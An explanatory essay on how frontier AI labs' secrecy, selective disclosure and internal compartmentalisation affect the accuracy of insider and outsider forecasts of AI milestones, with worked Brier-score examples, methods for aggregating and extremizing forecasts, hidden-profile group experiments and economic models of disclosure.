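# Private knowledge across competing labs and the reliability of expert AI forecasts

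## What AI companies keep private, and how forecasts are scored

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish part of what they learn and keep the rest from the public and from one another. Governments, investors and researchers want to know when AI will reach various milestones, which are capabilities defined precisely enough to tell when a system has reached them. They often ask insiders, the people who work at a frontier lab and see some of its unpublished results. Insiders have evidence that nobody outside has, but it comes from one lab, and most questions about milestones concern all of them.

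Suppose someone had asked an OpenAI researcher in the last days of August 2026 when AI would first solve one of the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The researcher might have known that OpenAI had started training a new internal model (one that a lab uses but has not released) on 28 August, a date the company disclosed three weeks later in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The researcher probably would not have known that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had made a breakthrough close to one of the prize problems on 15 August, after almost a year of work with AI tools. That problem asks whether smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon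 Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI staff heard rumours on 1 September, set the new model to work on the open prize problems, had a proof for Navier–Stokes on 5 September and published it on 8 September. An Anthropic employee asked the same question in August might have known about Alpöge's work, but would not have known about the OpenAI model that was about to solve the prize problem.

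### Four kinds of private knowledge

Private knowledge is what a lab knows about its models, methods or plans and has not made public. The most obvious kind is what its internal models can do. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing the model. They also estimate that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That was its first "reasoning" model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. When they wrote, they thought such gaps had mostly closed because competition pushed labs to release quickly. But in late 2026, more than two dozen sources told the Axios reporter Madison Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased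 AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the evidence is public. By OpenAI's count, the model it had begun training in August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics by 21 September, and the company had still not released it in early October.

A lab may also show a result while hiding the training methods behind it. In 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws, and that outsiders could have used them to predict progress. In 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder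 reported that critics complained the company gave no account of architecture, training data or costs, and that experts questioned how far the result would carry over to other fields. Leaving out the method is a serious omission for forecasters, who need it to judge how quickly the lab will progress beyond that score.

AI companies also keep private their plans and computing power, including when the next training run starts, how many chips it will use and when the product comes out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that such inputs are often proprietary or hard to verify. Plans also change for reasons that forecasters can't infer from earlier release dates. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for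 a recent model to allow for more security work.

Failed attempts are the hardest for outsiders to see. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. When a company publishes favourable results and withholds the rest, which is called selective disclosure, forecasters can't calculate the success rate. They would have much more reason to expect a solution to the next problem if the ten successes came from twelve attempts than if they came from a thousand.

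AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the recommendations of an independent advisory group, calls on labs that release many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its internal model, along with a repository that gave the number of problems tried as about 4,000, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. The families equal about 9% of the problems tried and the manuscripts about 18%. Neither figure is strictly a success rate, because a family can hold several papers and a paper need not match one problem, but having the total is still far better than having none.

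A cleaner test uses a list of problems that someone else has fixed in advance, so that everyone can count the misses. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that outside mathematicians had set from their own unpublished research. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

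A lab's failed methods matter at least as much as the problems its models fail to solve. Buck and Anders think OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. Outsiders who expected those gains would have forecast too early a date. Outsiders who don't know about a strong internal model err in the other direction, so a lack of private knowledge can lead people to expect either too much or too little.

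### Secrecy inside a lab, and how secrets get out

Nobody who works at a lab has a full view of it, because labs limit which staff may know about which projects, a practice called compartmentalisation. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing a Financial Times report, described a system at OpenAI called "tenting". McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which covers the same report, describes a policy that restricts which employees can see sensitive algorithms and whether they may discuss projects in shared spaces. Calvin French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from May 2024 to June 2025 (Thubron, *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*), recalled layered permissions on the company's internal chat system. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he regularly saw "news stories broken in the press that hadn't yet been announced internally".

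That is one engineer's memory, and the Financial Times relied on unnamed people, but the accounts agree. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and a lab's chief executive. So a survey respondent labeled "lab staff" may know a great deal about one project but no more than a newspaper reader about the one that matters.

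Outsiders learn about a lab's work in several ways. Publications are the most accurate source, and the lab decides what they contain and when they appear. Once a lab releases a product, anyone can test what the model can do, and rivals can train their own models on its outputs. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using this technique, called distillation. If a developer lets others download the model itself, outsiders can also learn a good deal about how such models are trained. A finished application, however, may reveal little about the underlying model.

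Researchers also carry private knowledge between labs when they change jobs. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had all worked at OpenAI before they joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, and Drew reported that OpenAI then hired all three back. A researcher who moves brings a sense of what is worth trying, learned partly from failures that neither employer published. Nothing suggests that these three took documents with them.

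Rumour is the fastest but least reliable way that private information spreads. Buck and Anders describe getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another, and say that some companies track their competitors' rumours well. Private information also reaches the press. In *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff at an internal question-and-answer session.

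The Navier–Stokes episode shows that a rumour can be informative even when its details are badly wrong. OpenAI heard that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the story to work by Alpöge and Buckmaster, whom it credits with priority on the Euler equations, a related problem. That is much less than the rumour claimed. The participants also disagree about what the rumour set off. OpenAI dates its whole effort from 1 September, but according to Scientific American, Buckmaster says OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after hearing of the pair's work. In either account, a vague report that something was possible was enough to redirect a rival lab within days.

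The insider lead is the time between a lab's staff learning something and informed outsiders learning it. Buck and Anders guess that it is about two and a half months. But insiders mostly have to wait for news about competing labs like everybody else, and they can also misjudge what those labs know. For example, Buck and Anders had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies had already discovered the training method behind its reasoning models.

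### Who makes the forecasts

Published AI researchers, lab staff and lab leaders are three of the five groups that recur in the evidence on AI forecasting. Published researchers answer the large surveys. They know the field's technical problems, but many have no access to any lab's internal results. Lab staff have that access, but only for the projects they are allowed to know about. Lab leaders can see results from across their lab and know its plans and budgets, but they also have money and reputation at stake in what they say in public. Sarma and colleagues note that some lab leaders expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, within one to four years.

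Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for their outstanding forecasting record on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is now known. Few have special knowledge of AI, but they are practiced at turning public evidence into probabilities. The last group is the general public, which serves mostly as a baseline. These groups overlap somewhat (a lab employee may publish papers, and anyone can join an open forecasting platform), so it matters how a study drew its sample.

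### Calibration and the Brier score

Comparing such groups requires a way to score their answers. Milestone forecasts are often given as dates, which are awkward to score, so tournaments usually ask for the probability that something will happen by a stated deadline.

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Suppose an outsider faces twenty yes-or-no questions about AI, has no reason to think any event is more likely than another, and answers 50% to each. If ten of the events happen, the outsider is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which ten. Suppose an insider instead answers 90% on ten of the questions and 10% on the other ten. If nine events from the first group happen and one from the second, the insider is also perfectly calibrated.

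The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, tells the two apart. For each question one takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference, and then averages over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. The outsider's error is 0.5 every time, which gives a score of 0.25. The insider has eighteen good answers at 0.1² = 0.01 each and two bad ones at 0.9² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.09. The drop from 0.25 to 0.09 is what the private knowledge was worth. But if the insider gives the same confident answers and only half of them turn out right, the score is 0.41, well behind the outsider who admitted to knowing nothing. (Brier's original version counts both outcomes of each question and comes out twice as large, so scores from different studies need checking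 before anyone compares them.)

Scores of this kind need many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Secrecy also makes scoring harder, because questions normally resolve on public information, and a capability probably exists inside the company that built it before the public learns of it. If OpenAI did keep o1 secret for ten months, someone who predicted in late 2023 that no lab would have such a model by the following summer would have seemed right that summer despite being wrong.

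### Three kinds of question

Private knowledge should help most in predicting what a single lab will do, such as whether OpenAI will release a certain model before June. Staff who work on the model know its state, and the leaders know the schedule. But outsiders can disrupt the plan. Schwartz and colleagues reported that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

Most headline questions about AI, including the one about the Millennium problems, are about when the first lab will reach a milestone. Inside knowledge helps some insiders much more than others with these questions. An insider whose own lab has already reached the milestone knows the answer, but one whose lab is nowhere near it can rule out only that lab for now and has learned very little about the others.

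Private knowledge should help least with forecasting AI's effects on society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but the pace still depends on customers, regulators and habits that no lab controls. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded, and part may reflect how long respondents expect adoption to take.

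The one exception has become more important. Social effects depend on whether a lab releases its models at all, and Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. People at the two companies are best placed to know how that debate is going, which would be useful to anyone forecasting AI's effect on employment.

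## How missing information changes a forecast

Suppose three labs are pursuing the same milestone, and each has a 20% chance of having already reached it in secret. The labs work independently, so learning whether one has succeeded doesn't change the probability for the others. A forecaster has to give the probability that at least one has succeeded.

An outsider who knows only these odds should forecast a 48.8% chance that at least one of the three labs has reached the milestone, since the chance that all three have failed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%. An insider at one of the labs can forecast better because they know that lab's result. If it has reached the milestone, the insider should say 100%. If it hasn't, the chance that the other two have also failed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the insider should say 36%.

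### Less sharp, but not biased

The insider says 100% a fifth of the time and 36% the rest of the time. Those answers average 48.8%, which is what the outsider says every time. The averages match because, when someone reasons correctly from part of the evidence, the possible effects of the missing part cancel out once each is weighted by how likely it is. So missing information doesn't make the outsider too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress on average, but it does keep the forecast near the middle, where it is less useful.

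The Brier score measures the loss. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The outsider's expected score is 0.488 × 0.512 = 0.250. The insider's is 0 when the insider's own lab has succeeded and 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230 when it hasn't, or 0.184 overall.

Statisticians often split the Brier score into three parts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses this split when comparing ways of combining forecasts. "Uncertainty" is the score of someone who always states the base rate, here 0.250. "Resolution" measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens more often from those where it happens less often, and is subtracted from the score. "Reliability" is a penalty added for poor calibration. The insider's score is 0.250 − 0.066 + 0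 = 0.184. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so inside knowledge has improved only the resolution.

### How an insider can do worse than an outsider

An insider who reasons "if we lack it, nobody has it" forecasts 0% whenever their own lab has failed. In 36% of those cases another lab has succeeded, and the forecast gets the worst possible score of 1. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, which is worse than the outsider's 0.250.

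This insider has the same evidence and resolution as the careful one, but incurs a reliability penalty of 0.104, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. The forecasts are also now biased, averaging 20% for an event that happens 48.8% of the time. An Anthropic employee would have made this mistake by concluding in late August 2026 that nobody could be days away from solving a Millennium problem, because Anthropic wasn't.

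Staff at a lab that is ahead can make the opposite error and assume that every other lab has what they have. Buck and Anders heard that this happened at OpenAI with its reasoning models. In the example, an insider whose lab has reached the milestone should expect 1.4 of the three labs to have reached it, including their own. An insider who assumes that all three have reached it will think rivals can release similar products much sooner than they actually can.

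Outsiders can also introduce bias. An outsider who treats the lack of an announcement as proof of failure forecasts 0% every time and scores 0.488. Silence can still be evidence of failure if labs usually announce their successes, which depends on their incentives. In all of these cases, the bias comes from a wrong belief about what the missing evidence would show.

### The value of inside knowledge depends on how alike the labs are

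So far we have assumed that the labs' results are independent, which is unrealistic because the labs read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire each other's researchers. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the underlying method is mature enough to reach the milestone. If it is, each lab has a 40% chance of having reached it, and if it isn't, no lab has. Each lab's overall chance is still 20%, but learning that one lab has succeeded now makes it more likely that the others have too.

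The outsider should now put the chance that at least one lab has succeeded at 39.2%, because successes cluster, which makes it more likely that no lab has succeeded. An insider whose lab has failed learns something about the method as well as about the lab. For this insider, the chance that the method is ripe falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the chance that at least one other lab has succeeded is 24%.

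| Expected Brier score | Independent labs | Linked labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| Insider who allows for the other labs | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Insider who assumes "if we lack it, nobody has it" | 0.288 | 0.192 |

The crude assumption is now wrong less often, and an insider who uses it comfortably beats the outsider, though the careful insider still does better. With these numbers, the crude insider and the outsider break even when the chance that the method is ripe is about 71%. Above that, the labs are so nearly independent that an insider who generalises from one lab would do better to give the outsider's answer. At the other extreme, if all three labs always succeeded or failed together, seeing one lab's result would be enough to answer the question.

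An insider's forecast is more reliable when labs use the same methods and progress depends on things they all have, such as more computing power, and less reliable when one lab bets on an unusual approach. Secrecy probably also makes these forecasts less reliable. If labs do keep their methods from one another, their progress should become less similar, and an insider's knowledge of one lab becomes a poorer guide to the others. Insiders have to judge how similar the labs are, but some of the evidence is private to the other labs.

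### Why the first lab arrives earlier than a typical lab

A question about the first lab to reach a milestone concerns the best of several efforts, which is usually well ahead of the average. In the three-lab example, a forecaster who gave the chance for a typical lab would say 20%, but the chance that at least one lab reaches the milestone is 48.8%.

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose the dates when three labs will reach a milestone are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected date of the first success is then 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations before the mean. If the standard deviation is twelve months, the first lab should arrive about ten months before the mean date. With two labs the gap is 0.56 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54. For quantities where higher is better, such as test scores, the best of three labs averages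 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

This limits what an insider can contribute. Suppose an insider knows that their own lab will reach the milestone exactly on the average date. Either of the other two labs could still be early, so the first success should come about eight months before that date. Without the insider's knowledge, the forecast was ten months before it, so knowing one lab's schedule exactly moves the forecast by only two months.

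A survey can give too late a date for the first success even if no respondent makes a mistake. If researchers ask staff at each lab when their own lab will succeed and then average the answers, they get the date for a typical lab, which is ten months too late as a forecast of the first success. This gap is smaller when the labs' dates tend to vary together. If half of the variance in the dates comes from causes that affect all three labs equally, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations, or about seven months. Researchers who subtract the full ten months when the labs are following the same path will forecast too early a date.

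### What averaging throws away

Each insider sees one lab, and averaging their three forecasts does not fully combine what they know. Suppose exactly one lab has succeeded. Its insider says 100%, the other two say 36%, and the average is 57%. That is close to even odds, even though all three have reasoned correctly and one is certain. If no lab has succeeded, all three say 36% and the average is 36%, although a brief conversation among them would establish that the answer is no.

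Averaging is still better than relying on one insider, with an expected Brier score of 0.141 compared with 0.184. But if the insiders shared their evidence, the score would be 0. Taking the median, as surveys often do, is worse than asking one insider at random, with an expected score of 0.224. When only one lab has succeeded, the median is 36%, unaffected by the one person who knows the answer.

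Averaging also makes forecasts less calibrated. In this example, the average is 57% only when at least one lab has succeeded, so the correct forecast is 100%, and it is 36% only when none has, so the correct forecast is 0%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that explains why: the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

How well averaging works depends on why forecasters disagree. If they all have the same evidence and make small random mistakes with it, averaging works very well because the mistakes cancel out. Satopää and colleagues consider this an implausible picture of most forecasting, and argue that people disagree mainly because they have, or choose to use, different parts of the evidence. In that case, the average of their forecasts is also a partial view of the evidence.

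They illustrate this with two coins in a basket, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees the drawn coin come up heads. A head is twice as likely from the two-headed coin as from the fair one, so each forecaster says 2/3. If both watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined answer. If they watched separate flips, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5. The two forecasts are the same in either case, so nobody can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip. The general rule in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is to average the evidence when it overlaps heavily and to do something closer to adding it when it does not.

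### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

One common correction is extremizing, or moving the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives two grounds for it. The first is that random errors near the ends of the scale mostly push forecasts towards the middle, since nobody can go below 0% or above 100%. The second is that forecasters give less extreme probabilities because each knows how much evidence they haven't seen. That caution is right for one person but excessive for a group whose members have between them seen most of the evidence.

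Satopää and colleagues work out how far to push. In their model a pool of evidence decides the outcome, and before seeing any of it everyone thinks the event 50% likely. Each of *N* forecasters uses a share δ of the pool, and λ is the proportion of that share that any two of them have in common. One first converts the probabilities to a scale based on the normal curve, on which 50% is zero, averages them there, and multiplies the result by

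γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ).

Suppose three forecasters each use a fifth of the evidence and all say 60%. If they all use the same fifth, the multiplier is 1 and the combined forecast stays at 60%. If any two of them share half their evidence, the multiplier is 1.6 and the combined forecast rises to 66%. If none of their evidence overlaps, the multiplier is 4.2 and the combined forecast is 86%.

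A test of the model used 123 world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The forecasts came from 44 superforecasters from a tournament run for the American intelligence services. The plain average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.132, and the model's combination scored 0.123. The gain was modest and the sample was small, with only 23 of the events happening, but tuning the method required no record of past outcomes.

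Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a larger test, on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. All the methods compared here gave more weight to recent forecasts. A plain average of the probabilities scored 0.122, where lower is better. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and multiplying the result by 1.55 lowered the score to 0.111. Sevilla chose 1.55 because it fitted these same questions, so some of the gain may not be real. But a multiplier of about 1.73, which Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, did equally well. The best score, 0.106, came from pushing the forecasts away from the base rate of 36% instead of 50%. Sevilla calculated that base rate from how the questions turned out, so forecasters couldn't have used that exact figure at the time.

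In the three-lab example, a multiplier of 1.6, which worked best on Metaculus for plain averages of probabilities, would change 57% to 62% and 36% to 28%. Both changes are in the right direction, and the expected score improves from 0.141 to 0.099. But 62% is still far below the 100% that the evidence supports. A fixed multiplier can't account for the fact that one of the three people has seen the finished model.

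### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing treats agreement as independent confirmation, which it often isn't. Suppose three outsiders each start at 48.8% and hear the same rumour that some lab has succeeded, and the rumour is credible enough to double the odds. Each should now forecast 66%. The combined forecast should also be 66%, because all three heard the same rumour. Extremizing with a multiplier of 1.6 would raise it to 74%. If the rumour is false or exaggerated, as the one about two solved Millennium problems was, extremizing makes the shared error worse.

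*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) examines when an average of forecasts should be moved away from the base rate and when it should be moved toward it. Averaging two forecasts counts what everyone knew at the start twice, which is a reason to push the average away from the base rate. But if the forecasters also share evidence that the person combining their answers lacks, each answer adds less new information than it seems to, and that person should push less. Sometimes the best combination is closer to the base rate than the average is. Across several public data sets, the paper's method moved the average toward the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases. The data sets in an earlier draft, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), concerned loan defaults and defective used cars, and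 the forecasts came from algorithms, so the percentages don't carry over to experts on AI. But the range does show that it would be unsafe to adjust every average by the same multiplier.

Published AI forecasters read the same benchmark results and many of the same commentators, and on open platforms they can see each other's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues note that when superforecasters work in teams, their average often needs little or no extremizing, because each member's forecast already reflects most of what the group knows. I expect the same of a panel of outside AI experts.

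Forecasts from insiders at different labs are better candidates for extremizing, because each insider has separate knowledge of the home lab. But the standard signals for how much to extremize can mislead. In a comment on Sevilla's work, Neyman suggested extremizing less when forecasts are close together, since agreement probably means that people have the same information. That is sensible for a crowd on a public platform, but three insiders who all say 36% agree perfectly while sharing no private information, and the right answer is 0%. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that pulling back toward the base rate is more often right when the forecasts fall on both sides of it. With one success among three independent labs, the forecasts of 100%, 36% and 36% fall on both sides of the 48.8% base rate, but the right answer is 100%.

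Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical result also assumes that each additional forecaster adds less than the one before, which is not true of independent labs. If insiders from three independent labs pool their evidence one at a time, the expected score falls from 0.250 with no insiders to 0.184, then 0.102, then 0. Each insider improves the score more than the last because a "no" from one lab means little until the others have answered too. (With linked labs, the gains do shrink, as the score falls from 0.238 to 0.146, 0.064 and 0.) A panel with staff from only two of the three independent labs therefore misses the largest single reduction in uncertainty.

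### Why talking doesn't solve it

Forecasting would be much simpler if forecasters told each other what they knew. For four decades, psychologists have used a set-up called a hidden profile to study how well groups share information. In this set-up, the facts known to the whole group point to a poor choice, and the better choice becomes clear only if members combine the facts that each of them alone knows.

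*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example. Three people all know the same two facts that incriminate a suspect, and each also knows a different fact that suggests he is innocent. Each would vote guilty, with two reasons to convict and one to acquit, but together they have three reasons to acquit and two to convict. Someone who saw only the votes and took them for independent judgments would be even more confident in the wrong verdict.

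*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment. Groups of four university students had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read everything. In another 38, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each member. The experimenters hid some of the bad points of A's rivals in the same way. Each group as a whole still had every fact, and the instructions warned all participants that others might have information they lacked.

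Eighty-three percent of the groups in which everyone had read everything chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct this. Where the hidden facts had tilted members towards B, support for A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. All seven groups with divided information that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred it.

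Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and here the hidden facts had already skewed those preferences. The students later remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than they had before the discussion, even though most members had known those points from the start.

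Later work confirms the pattern. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, by Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), reports from the same analysis that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the members' unique information was mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of discussion spent on it. So mentioning each private fact matters more than discussing it at length. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, found that sharing information was associated with better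 team performance in every kind of setting they compared.

Sharing missing information does not always correct people's judgments. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave people partial information, then a transcript of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Similarly, an insider who hears about a rival lab's breakthrough may discount it because it doesn't fit what they have seen at their own lab.

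Some changes in procedure help. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they did not know what the others preferred, and 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. A panel of AI forecasters that begins by comparing probabilities is also putting preferences before facts. Groups also did better when members knew who had information on what. This is easy to arrange when the members work for different labs.

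Groups of AI systems have the same difficulty. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. Single models with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups of models with the facts divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time, and larger groups did worse. The models could use a fact once another model had mentioned it, but they seldom sought facts that had not been mentioned. When people did three of the tasks, 12.5% chose correctly before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% when they had all the facts. Discussion helped these groups, unlike those in 1985, but it closed only just over half the gap.

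*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to AI groups, which decides at each step who should speak and what to ask them. To challenge or clarify the group's view, it calls on the member who disagrees most with the others, and to find new evidence, it calls on the one who has spoken least. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over fixed turns and open discussion, and it sometimes beat groups in which every member had all the evidence. In the three-lab example, the member who disagrees most would be the insider at the one lab that had succeeded.

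That insider would probably not be free to answer. Most hidden-profile experiments assume that everyone in the group wants it to succeed. *Motivated information processing in group decision making* (Toma and Vasiljevic, 2012) questions that assumption. Staff of competing labs have contracts and careers that depend on keeping the decisive fact secret, so a panel of them would probably share less than the students did, even with a good chair. A prediction market could reduce this problem, since people can trade on a fact without disclosing it.

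Some facts would change the forecast only if they were combined. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short forum post, raises the possibility that labs with good security each hold different insights, which together would be enough to train a much more capable model than any one lab could. Insiders could then be right that their own labs are years from a milestone but wrong about how soon it would come if two labs merged or agreed to cooperate.

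## Why companies reveal, hide or exaggerate their progress

Insiders are rarely free to share what they know, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. To interpret an impressive score, a confident prediction or silence, a forecaster has to consider what the company would have published if its results had been different.

### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that secrecy would be pointless if certain assumptions held. Both assume that sellers know how good their product is and can prove it for free. Sellers may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any claim.

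Suppose five firms have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each wants outsiders to think as highly of it as possible. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average quality, 3. The firms with 4 and 5 do better by proving their quality, so they disclose. Outsiders then know that the silent firms have 1, 2 or 3 and assume 2, so the firm with 3 discloses. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the firm with 2 discloses too. Only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing, and outsiders can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

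AI labs don't behave like these firms, so a forecaster can't assume that a lab that hasn't announced a milestone hasn't reached it. The labs differ partly because disclosure has drawbacks for them and partly because outsiders don't know what information they have.

### Disclosure that helps rivals

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of disclosing, such as the advantage that rivals gain from what they learn. Suppose the cost is 1.2 points for every firm. When all five are silent and outsiders assume 3, the firm with 5 discloses because it still gets 3.8. The average of the silent firms falls to 2.5, so the firm with 4 discloses too, for a net 2.8. The silent average is now 2. The firm with 3 would get only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Outsiders can then tell only that a silent firm has between 1 and 3. If disclosure costs more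 than 2 points, even the firm with 5 does better by staying silent, so no firm discloses.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount. For AI labs the cost probably rises with the importance of the result, since rivals gain more from learning about an excellent training method than about a mediocre one. Suppose disclosure is free for firms with values of 1, 2 and 3, costs the firm with 4 half a point, and costs the firm with 5 two and a half points. The firm with 4 discloses, and then so does the firm with 3. Outsiders then value each silent firm at 2.67, the average of 1, 2 and 5. The best firm would get only 2.5 by disclosing, so it stays silent. This is only one of the stable outcomes, because all the firms would disclose if outsiders always assumed the worst about silent ones. But it shows that a silent lab can be either far behind or far ahead.

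### Companies that may have nothing to report

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops a different assumption, that outsiders know the firm has something to disclose. Suppose there are ten firms. Five have no test results and can't prove that they have none. The other five have results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and disclosure is free again. The firms with 3, 4 and 5 disclose. The firms with 1 and 2 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them from the five without results. If those five also average 3 in quality, the seven silent firms average about 2.6, so the two weak firms get a better reputation than they would by disclosing.

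When a lab hasn't announced a milestone, outsiders usually can't tell whether it tried and failed, never tried, or is halfway through a training run.

### What to infer from silence

Both complications come down to one number, the share of successes that a lab would have announced by now. In the three-lab example, each lab had a 20% chance of having reached the milestone. Suppose that was the estimate before anyone took the labs' silence into account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

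| Share of successes a lab would have announced by now | Chance that one silent lab has succeeded | Chance that at least one of three silent labs has |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 17% | 42% |
| 50% | 11% | 30% |
| 90% | 2% | 7% |

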